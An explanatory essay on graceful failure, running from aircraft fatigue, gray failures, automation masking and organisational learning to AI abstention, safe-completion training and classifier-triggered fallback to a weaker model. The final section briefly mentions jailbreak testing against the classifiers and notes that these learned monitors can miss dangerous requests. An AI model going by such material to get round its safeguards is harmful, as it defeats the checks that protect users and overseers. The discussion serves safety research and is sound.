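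The calculation fails if corrosion creates a long, shallow crack or a pressure surge raises the stress. Someone also has to notice the leak and shut the plant down, and a leak of poisonous gas is itself an accident.

Fail-fast software applies a similar idea. The program checks its own data as it runs, and when it finds something that should be impossible, such as an order for minus three items, it stops and reports the problem. This shortens the period Rushby described, when an error sits unnoticed inside a computer. It also makes the fault easier to find, because the program stops close to where things went wrong. In an aircraft, a fail-fast part needs another part ready to take over.

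Crash-only software has no normal shutdown procedure. Operators stop it by killing the process, and every start runs the recovery routine, so faults in that routine show up early. In most programs the routine runs only after a crash, and a fault in it can stay hidden for years. For this design to work, the program has to save important data outside itself as it runs, and other programs have to be able to repeat their requests safely.

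Automatic restarts can also hide problems. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a storage server in Microsoft's Azure cloud service that was running out of capacity. A reporting bug hid the shortage, so the system kept sending the server data until it crashed. It restarted, looked healthy, received more data and crashed again. When the system removed the server, the extra load pushed other servers into the same cycle, causing a cascading failure. A limit on restarts, with an alert when a server reached it, would probably have got a person involved sooner.

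### Fault injection

Engineers can check whether their safeguards and alarms work by causing faults on purpose (fault injection), but the result applies only to the faults they choose. For the 707-100, Boeing fitted the stabiliser with a pin designed to snap under the test load and showed that the rest of the stabiliser could carry that load.

After Lusaka, Boeing ran similar tests on the later stabiliser and found that its ability to survive a failure depended on where the failure occurred. When Boeing removed the upper attachment pin, much as in the case it had analysed for certification, the structure took two-thirds of the load from a severe gust without damage. But when Boeing cut the top chord where the crack had been, about 36 centimetres from the pin, part of the beam tore under the load of a normal approach. The whole beam broke when Boeing loaded the unrepaired stabiliser twice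 more.

Diagnostics also need to be tested with realistic faults. Houtermans warns that checks for disagreement between channels may miss such faults, and his own sample program for three speed sensors has this problem. He describes logic that compares the sensors with one another, but the program only checks whether each reading is plausible on its own. A sensor stuck at the normal running speed would pass, leaving the machine with two working sensors and no alarm. A test that froze a sensor at a normal reading would reveal this gap, but one that injected an impossible reading would not.

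Some internet companies inject faults into live services by switching off working servers. This exposes weaknesses that a test laboratory would not reproduce, but it disrupts service for users if the backup fails, so engineers limit how much of the service each experiment can affect. Switching off a server also produces the easiest kind of failure to detect.

### When backups and automation hide decline

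Many failures in large computer systems are partial. A network switch may drop a few packets, or a server may answer slowly. Huang and colleagues call it a gray failure when at least one user of a system notices a problem but the system's own monitor does not detect it. For example, the part of a server that handles requests may be stuck while another part keeps sending the regular "heartbeat" signal that shows the server is running. The monitor misses the problem because, like a watchdog timer, it detects only a missing signal.

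Adding backups can make such failures more damaging. Suppose a data centre has n central switches, and answering one request means sending m messages, each through a switch chosen at random. The probability that the request uses a particular switch at least once is:

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ

A network routes messages around a switch that has stopped completely, but it keeps using one that only drops packets now and then. If a request sends 20 messages, each through one of 4 switches chosen at random, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that at least one message goes through the faulty switch, so nearly every request risks a delay.

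If one switch is partly faulty, a request that involves 100 messages will almost certainly use it, even when there are 8 switches. Doubling the number of switches from 4 to 8 protects better against complete failures, but it roughly doubles the chance that at least one switch is partly faulty. If each switch has a 1 per cent chance of being partly faulty, that chance rises from 3.9 to 7.7 per cent.

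Huang and colleagues point out that when a system hides every partial failure, nobody replaces the parts that seem to work, so broken parts can slowly accumulate until there are more than the system can tolerate. They recommend measuring several signs of health instead of relying on a heartbeat, sending test messages along the routes that customers use, and combining reports from many machines. Too many test messages, however, can overload a system that is already under strain. Huang and colleagues base their view that gray failures cause most cloud incidents on their experience at Microsoft. Li and Huang (2024) gave much the same account of major breakdowns in a later talk, *Gray Failure*.

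Automation can hide decline in a similar way. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, was at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot held it nearly level by turning the control wheel to the left, but it could not use the rudder, which pilots normally use in this situation.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what the crew could see. For almost three minutes, the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign of trouble in the cockpit was the control wheel, which the autopilot eventually turned about 23 degrees to the left. The captain was watching the airspeed and did not have his hands on the wheel. The autopilot then reached its limit, and the aircraft began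 to roll. By the time the captain disconnected it, the aircraft had banked more than 45 degrees, and it fell to 9,500 feet before he regained control. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain's failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The procedure in his training manual was to disconnect the autopilot after an engine failure and centre the wheel with the rudder. But the NTSB wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, and that masking is at least partly a matter of design.

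The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the problem two years earlier. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about her paper of the same name, quotes her warning that automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting for it, so that the trend isn't apparent until it is out of control. She recommended that the equipment also monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements. On Flight 006, such monitoring could have triggered an alert as the wheel moved further from centre.

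Bainbridge also argued against designing computers to degrade gracefully, because this makes failures harder to monitor. She wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously." She accepted that many systems cannot simply shut down. Designers can keep the service of those systems steady while telling operators that it has lost a backup. In Houtermans's example of the rotating machine, the alarm shows that the overspeed protection is degraded and how many sensors remain.

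A failure may go unrepaired even after an alarm announces it. Houtermans warns that operators may not understand such an alarm or know who should respond, and that some systems run in degraded mode for months. The alarm therefore needs a named person responsible for it, as well as the time limit on degraded running. Designers can also alternate the main unit and its backup in normal service, so that a failed backup is discovered at the next changeover.

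### Keeping the evidence

An alarm can alert operators to a failure without helping anyone explain it. Explaining a failure takes a record that begins before anyone notices the problem and that survives the failure. Flight recorders keep such a record. At Lusaka they helped investigators after the accident, though they had given the crew no warning.

The 707 carried two recorders near its tail. One scratched eight measurements, including speed, altitude and flap position, onto metal foil, and the other taped the sounds in the cockpit. The crash badly damaged both, but investigators could still read them. The tape held no sign that the crew had noticed anything wrong before a half-second noise of breaking structure, about five seconds before impact. The foil showed an ordinary approach. The recordings and tests of the metal let Wilkinson rule out both a violent manoeuvre and substandard material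 and concentrate on the design.

Neither recorder measured the crack. Metallurgists reconstructed its growth from the broken surface and found that, for much of its life, it had advanced about a millimetre every 125 flights. The foil recorder itself had an unrevealed failure, because the time marks on one side of the foil were illegible, probably because of a worn stylus.

Recorders can also correct what people remember. The crew of Flight 006 believed that their attitude instruments had failed and that the other three engines had lost power during the dive. The NTSB concluded from the recorded data and other evidence that those engines had kept running, and that the crew had most likely become disoriented and disbelieved working instruments. Gaps in the recording also showed that the flight engineer had switched on the standby ignition later than he recalled, because some measurements dropped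 out whenever it was on.

Restarting a failed program restores the service but erases the program's working memory, which may hold the only evidence of what caused the failure. Designers can have the program save a copy of that memory before it restarts and store its logs on another machine. These precautions matter for AI agents too.

Before the Lusaka accident, mechanics had replaced several fasteners near the root of the stabiliser with weaker ones, but Wilkinson found no record of why. He thought the originals had probably bent or loosened, which would have been an early sign of the high loads that caused the crack. Loose fasteners are common and usually harmless, so the mechanics had little reason to report them. Wilkinson recommended that airlines report defects in critical structures to the manufacturer and the regulator, who could then look for patterns across the fleet.

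## Do organisations learn from their failures?

When Wilkinson asked airlines to report defects after the Lusaka crash, commercial aviation already had a routine for learning from accidents and was building another for smaller failures. Flying became much safer over the same decades, and other industries now treat these routines as a model. It is harder to establish how much of the improvement they caused.

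### How aviation turns failures into changes

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigating air accidents in Annex 13 to its founding treaty. The country where an aircraft crashes normally runs the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative. Under Annex 13, the investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents. Any proceedings to assign blame are supposed to be separate, so that witnesses have less reason to keep quiet.

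Investigators cannot change aircraft or procedures themselves, so they send recommendations to the people who can. Under Annex 13, a country that receives a recommendation has 90 days to say what it is doing about it or why it will not act. In the United States, the NTSB publishes the replies and grades them as acceptable or unacceptable. A regulator can still refuse a recommendation or take years to act on it, but the refusal or delay is public.

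Accidents reveal problems only after they have done harm. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. The plane hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

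The FAA responded with a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the scheme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and the FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

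ASRS reports can show that a problem exists, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports about one airport could mean that the airport has become more dangerous or that pilots there have become more willing to report. Immunity also gives pilots a stronger reason to report their own violations than to report a confusing chart that caused no violation.

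### What explains the fall in accident rates?

Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) reproduces accident rates for large American airlines from the late 1950s to the mid-1980s. The table shows three of them, in accidents per million departures.

| Airline | 1957–60 | 1971–75 | 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 24.8 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| United | 11.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Delta | 10.9 | 11.6 | 1.6 |

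ASRS opened in 1976. Three-quarters of American's improvement and nearly all of United's came before that, so ASRS cannot have caused it. Delta improved only afterwards, which is consistent with ASRS having helped, but one airline has so few accidents that its rate can vary widely by chance. Annex 13 dates from 1951, before the table begins, so the table allows no before-and-after comparison.

Over the same decades airlines replaced piston engines with more reliable jets, and radar and flight simulators improved. Better technology could also explain why flying became safer, but it overlaps with learning because accidents can lead regulators to require new technology. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

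The case for aviation's routines is strongest when it rests on particular changes. After investigators traced the Lusaka crash to a cracked chord, the FAA ordered inspections and an extra chord, which dealt with the problem. Nobody can say how much of the overall fall in accidents came from thousands of such changes.

Airlines under the same rules also learn at different speeds. Haunschild and Sullivan give the example of the Air France Concorde that crashed in 2000. In 1995, British Airways had recommended a change to the aircraft's water deflector, but investigators found that Air France had not made it.

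### Do organisations improve after they fail?

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, compared how past successes and failures affected later rocket launches, and concluded that organisations learn more from failure. Rocket launches seem well suited to this question because there are many of them and a failure is hard to miss. The figures here come from strategy+business' summary of the study, *Making the Most of Failure*. The data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail than those that had not. Madsen and Desai estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success.

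The statistical method may account for much of these results. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested the usual approach, which predicts the outcome of each attempt from the running totals of earlier successes and failures. They applied it to 1,000 randomly simulated histories in which nobody learned anything, and in most of them they still found significant learning from failure.

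The reason can be seen in an imaginary rocket maker with a fixed 1 per cent chance of failure at every launch. If we group its launches by the number of earlier failures, each group is a run of successes that ends with one failure, because that failure moves the next launch into a new group. Within each group, the failure comes when the count of past successes is highest, so the method makes successes appear to raise the chance of failure. Each failure is also followed by a new run of successes, so failures seem to make later launches safer.

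Bennett and Snyder then applied the method to 41,704 American liver transplants, counting an operation as a failure if the patient died within a day. The method again indicated strong learning from failure. But when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent learning was about twice as large.

They also ran a simpler test on about 111,600 transplants to see whether a death made the next patient at the same centre safer. Instead, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher after a death, against an average of about 1.1 per cent. This doesn't prove that failure makes surgeons worse, since a short-staffed fortnight could cause two deaths in a row. The test also covered at most the previous ten operations, so it would miss a lesson that took a year to change how a hospital worked.

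Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among those that used this method. They did not reanalyse its data, and they say organisations may still learn from failure. But the launch study's figures of 89 and 34 per cent look much more precise than the method can support.

### Varied failures may teach more

Haunschild and Sullivan's own study asks which kinds of failure airlines learn from. They examined 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997, sorting the causes into 23 categories. They then scored how varied the causes were:

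Diversity = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An event with a single cause scores 0. An event with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer of them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the average diversity of causes within each event was associated with about 0.9 fewer events per 100,000 departures, against an average of about 4. When Haunschild and Sullivan measured diversity across all of an airline's recent events together, the number of past events no longer had a clear effect.

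An airline executive gave an example of how an organisation might learn from its failures. One of his airline's pilots took off without having the ice removed from the aircraft. Within a year, the airline's mechanics forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Either event alone would have been easy to blame on the people involved. Because the two were so different, the airline looked for something they shared, and found a culture of putting on-time departures first.

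The benefit appeared mainly in airlines that flew one or a few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets seemed instead to improve as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan also could not tell whether it was the airlines or the individual pilots that had learned.

Haunschild and Sullivan's study is the more convincing of the two, although Bennett and Snyder also list it among those with a risky design. Bennett and Snyder found false learning in random data even when they used an organisation's age in place of its successes. However, Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the previous three years, which is close to the remedy Bennett and Snyder recommend. Haunschild and Sullivan's main result also concerns the variety of failures, and the flaw would not obviously make varied causes look more instructive.

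### People who fail, and people who report it

Individuals don't learn from failure automatically either. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,674 participants in total. People answered questions with two possible answers and then heard whether they were right, so the feedback always revealed the correct answer. On a later test, they remembered less from the questions they had got wrong, even when they could earn money by learning. They learned as much from others' failures as from others' successes, so Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that failure threatens self-esteem and makes people stop paying attention.

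Bennett and Snyder mention a similar finding by Staats and Gino (2013), that heart surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. The statistical flaw pushes results in the other direction, so it probably did not produce this finding, but the finding could have arisen because some surgeons took on harder patients.

Training can change how people respond to failure. Keith and Frese (2008) combined 24 studies of "error management training", in which instructors encourage learners to make mistakes and treat them as useful. On average, these learners did moderately better than people whose training steered them away from errors. The two lines of research are consistent if people learn from failure when it does not embarrass them, which is also the reasoning behind ASRS.

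Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found that a high count of recorded failures can be a good sign. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared drug errors in eight hospital nursing teams. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but their recorded rates were higher. A researcher who did not know the error rates then observed the teams and found that people in the teams with high rates talked about mistakes more openly. Edmondson concluded that these teams were probably reporting more of their errors. Eight teams is a small sample, but a manager who rewarded the ward with the fewest reports could easily be rewarding staff for not reporting their errors.

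Edmondson's later interviews suggest that people stay silent to avoid blame. Executives told her that perhaps 2 to 5 per cent of failures in their organisations deserved blame, but that the organisations treated 70 to 90 per cent as if they did.

### Near misses that look like successes

People can learn about a danger from a near miss without suffering the harm, but they often take it as evidence of safety instead. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager similarly to the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed differently from both.

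In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, but they did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. This counts against an explanation Dillon and Tinsley considered, that people were responding sensibly to evidence, since a system that survives a near miss may be sturdier than they had thought.

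The wording of a near miss also affects how people respond to it. A later study, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), found that people became more complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened.

Leaders can influence which of these views prevails. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research by Madsen and colleagues on NASA's records. NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised a project's importance and stressed safety over goals such as efficiency.

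### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. Because of where the leak was, the gauge that operators used to judge how much water they had showed the level rising. They thought the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realised what had happened and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, and its fuel was unharmed.

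Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Again the water level misled the operators and they cut back the emergency cooling. A lamp in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. This reactor had been running at 97 per cent power. The leak continued for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

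Several people had understood the earlier event. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same sequence at full power could well have damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to tell operators not to cut the emergency cooling too soon. Another department worried that this advice might cause a different problem. Nobody answered that question for months, and the advice did not reach Three Mile Island. An inspector at the US nuclear regulator who was worried about Davis-Besse finally met two of its commissioners six days before the accident.

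Davis-Besse was a clear precursor of Three Mile Island, but the lesson did not spread beyond the organisation that had learned it. The same thing happened with the United crew's near miss before the TWA crash.

### The Space Shuttle's two accidents

The Space Shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in. The designers did not expect the gas to reach the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged one. Engineers studied the damage and judged it tolerable, and the shuttle kept flying. More damage followed on later flights, and the joints still held.

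The second O-ring in the space shuttle's booster joints was meant to be a backup. In 1982 NASA accepted that it might not seal if the joint flexed, and stopped counting it as a backup. NASA then issued a waiver that let flights continue.

On the eve of Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. The discussion concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that damage was much more common in the cold. O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below. The company's managers overruled their engineers, a joint failed, and all seven crew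 members died.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind this decision the normalisation of deviance. People find something that departs from their own standards, decide after analysis that it is acceptable, and then use it as the standard for judging the next departure. In her account, NASA's staff mostly followed the rules, and each decision seemed reasonable given the ones before it. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains that the shuttle was still experimental and had anomalies on every mission, so one more did not stand out as a sign of danger.

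After the Challenger disaster, NASA hired more safety staff, gave them higher status and strengthened its procedures, according to UT Austin's *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016). But the effect faded as pressure to meet deadlines returned. UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) gives common reasons for this kind of forgetting, including staff turnover, new leadership and a long period without serious errors, which means that a safety programme's own success can weaken it.

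In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth two weeks later, killing its crew of seven. According to ScienceBlog, foam had struck shuttles on at least seven earlier launches. Foam had also come off during an Atlantis launch a few months before Columbia's. The magazine strategy+business describes NASA's inquiry into that incident as minimal and the one after Columbia, which recommended 29 changes, as exhaustive.

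Seven safe flights despite foam strikes were much weaker evidence that foam was harmless than they seemed. If each strike had a 1 in 10 chance of destroying the shuttle, it would still survive seven in a row almost half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). NASA needed an engineering reason to believe that the strikes were safe, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the agency had tolerated them without a sufficient reason.

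### Are some accidents inevitable?

Three Mile Island led the sociologist Charles Perrow to argue that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called these "normal accidents" in his 1984 book of that name. They happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one creates more interactions.

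Perrow also thought such systems make contradictory demands on management, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

A group of researchers at Berkeley disagreed after studying organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. They found that these organisations constantly look for small failures, train heavily and shift authority when conditions change. On a carrier, rank governs routine work, but even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing.

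Three Mile Island itself is a difficult example for Perrow. Operators at Davis-Besse had already been through much the same sequence, and Dunn had described where it could lead. Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, because a large plant produces many reports and most lead nowhere. This explains why people miss warnings, but it also implies that better sorting of the reports might have prevented the accident.

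High-reliability researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that less safe organisations lacked the same habits. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested their theory and Perrow's against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had detonated by accident, which seemed to support high-reliability theory, but Sagan judged that Perrow's theory fitted better. He found a series of close calls, some of which the safety systems had helped to cause, and organisations that often protected their reputations instead of investigating fully.

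The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow did not say how many accidents to expect, so a long safe record does not refute him. Haunschild and Sullivan note that Perrow later suggested airlines might have few serious accidents partly because information about errors spreads efficiently among them. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) proposes such learning as a bridge between the two theories. Even if a complex system will always produce surprises, people can still prevent the same one from recurring.

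### Do small incidents predict large ones?

Many safety programmes assume that reducing minor accidents will also prevent major ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

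Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio of large to small accidents, because his records have not survived. Frank Bird (1969) examined about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found a different ratio. The difference matters because large and small accidents often have different causes.

Suppose a refinery has 290 slips and cuts a year and 10 gas leaks, and that only gas leaks can cause an explosion. Halving the slips and cuts would reduce total incidents by 48 per cent but leave the risk of an explosion unchanged. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel found that the company had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries for a sign that its processes were safe too. Five years later, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious personal injury,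 when an explosion killed 11 people.

The evidence from aviation is mixed. Haunschild and Sullivan analysed fatal and non-fatal accidents together because earlier research had found that the same factors seemed to affect both. But Barnett and Wang (2000) compared large American airlines in the 1990s and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. Fatal crashes were too rare for the comparison to prove much, and the safer airlines may have reported more of their incidents, as in Edmondson's hospitals.

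Heinrich's idea is easier to defend when the small and large events share a mechanism. A relief valve that sticks open at low power can also stick open at full power, and analysts can use such precursors to estimate the risk of accidents that have not happened yet. A drilling company that wants early warning of a blowout should therefore count unexpected flows of gas into its wells separately from minor injuries such as sprained ankles.

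## What does graceful failure look like in an AI system?

An AI model's wrong answers usually look just like its right ones, so they are harder to detect than a relief valve that has stuck open and is leaking water. Designers of AI systems therefore have to limit the harm from failures they may not be able to see.

### Why a learned model rarely signals its own failure

Most current AI systems are learned models. Engineers adjust a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples in its training data, instead of writing rules for it. An ordinary program often stops with an error message on input its author did not plan for. A learned model does the same arithmetic on any input, so it nearly always produces an output.

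Take an image classifier trained only on pictures of cats and dogs. It calculates a score for each animal and turns the two scores into a probability:

P(dog) = e^(dog score) / (e^(dog score) + e^(cat score))

If someone gives a picture of a toaster to a classifier that can only answer "dog" or "cat", it might score dog at 8 and cat at 3. The softmax formula converts those scores into a 99.3 per cent probability that the toaster is a dog. Softmax only compares the two options with each other, so the probability can be high even when neither fits.

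Language models produce text one fragment at a time, using similar probabilities to select each fragment. These probabilities reflect which words are likely to come next, and that is only loosely related to whether a statement is true. A common misconception can have a high probability, while the probability of a correct answer may be split among several wordings.

### Declining the uncertain cases

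In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and declines otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error rate if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence scores than correct ones.

Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Its designers make it decline the 200 cases in which it is least confident, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. The last column shows the average result if the confidence scores were worthless and the model in effect declined 200 cases at random.

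| | Answers everything | Declines the least confident 200 | Declines 200 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 760 | 720 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Selective error rate | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Declining halves the error rate only because wrong answers tend to have lower confidence scores. It also gives up 140 right answers to avoid 60 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a declined case 0 and a wrong answer −c, declining is better when 60c is more than 140, which means an error must do more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Errors are likely to be that harmful in drug dosing, but unlikely to be in film recommendations.

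Suppose a system scores 1 for a right answer, loses c for a wrong one and scores 0 for abstaining. If its answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − c(1 − p). This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c), so the threshold for answering is 75 per cent when c is 3 and 90 per cent when c is 9. To use this rule, engineers need calibrated confidence scores, meaning that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. If a model is consistently overconfident, they can adjust its scores to match its accuracy on test cases. But the adjustment may not hold for cases unlike those tested, which are often where the model is most likely to fail.

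Somebody also has to handle the 200 declined cases. If a person gets 5 per cent of them wrong, that adds 10 errors to the model's 40, for a total of 50, half the original number. But the model would have got 30 per cent of these cases wrong, and they may be hard for people too. A hurried reviewer who also got 30 per cent wrong would bring the total back to 100.

### Do language models know when they are unsure?

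Research from 2025 suggests that language models have some useful sense of their own uncertainty but often do not act on it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) partly blame how developers score models. Most tests give no points for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before answering, and setting the penalty for errors to match. At a 75 per cent threshold, a wrong answer would lose 3 points, as in the rule above.

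OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models alongside that paper. On a set of short factual questions, the older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 per cent, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52 per cent, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. The newer model made about a third as many errors and gave almost as many right answers, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of declining.

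Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have a mixed record of expressing uncertainty. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that their stated confidence was better calibrated than that of their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should decline, such as ones with a false premise or missing information, and found that training for reasoning made models 24 per cent worse at declining on average.

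These results are compatible, because a model may rank its answers to ordinary questions well and still fail to detect that a question has no answer. An engineer who sets a threshold using only answerable questions would miss this weakness. Developers also need to repeat these measurements for each new model, since training changes a model's confidence as well as its abilities.

### Making the remaining errors milder

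An accurate answer can also be a failure if it helps someone do harm. Developers traditionally trained models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. A model trained this way answers in full when it mistakes a malicious user for a harmless one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) tests OpenAI's model o3 with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, and refused completely when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

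Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, is to train the model on whether its answer is safe. They call this safe-completion. The model can answer fully, give general information without usable details, or decline and suggest something safer. During training, one automatic grader scores the safety of each response, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is:

r = h × s

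Dangerous instructions earn nothing, however helpful they are, because s is 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, while a safe general explanation with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. The formula therefore rewards the model for being helpful while staying safe. But a slightly unsafe response can still earn more than a fully safe one. With h = 0.9 and s = 0.8, it would earn 0.72.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. They trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe-completions. The safe-completion model was safer on requests whose purpose was unclear and about as safe on others, except for slightly more violations on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5's answers were also safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and 10 on malicious ones, but those models differ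 in much more than their safety training.

Part of the evidence that failures became milder comes from 620 prompts related to biological risks, on which 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers in total, so the share did not fall simply because it committed more minor violations. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the model it was compared with, but it was more helpful and its failures were less severe.

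An automatic grader produced all those figures, so OpenAI also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 requests without showing them its policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 per cent of the other model's, and the share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and the other model's in 30 per cent.

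This is good evidence that the method makes single answers less harmful in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence that the method protects against determined attackers, because the training scores one response at a time and an attacker can ask for several harmless-looking pieces and put them together. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It leaves the boundary between answering and refusing unchanged, but adds explanations and alternatives to the refusals.

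### Falling back to a weaker model

Another fail-soft design hands a risky request to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with this design in June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If they detect a sensitive subject such as hacking or advanced biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

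This resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor passes control from a complex controller to a simple one. But engineers can verify a Simplex backup, while Opus 4.8 is another learned model with safeguards of its own. It is safer for these requests mainly because it can give an attacker less help. The monitor is also a learned model, so it can miss a dangerous request without any sign. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. However, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

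An imprecise monitor needs a wide safety margin here, as it does in Simplex. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including many that were almost certainly harmless, rather than delay the release by weeks or months. In August the company retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its own tests. A fallback makes a wide margin easier to tolerate, because most people caught by mistake still get an answer. It helps professional biologists less, because the classifier still sends their work to a weaker model.

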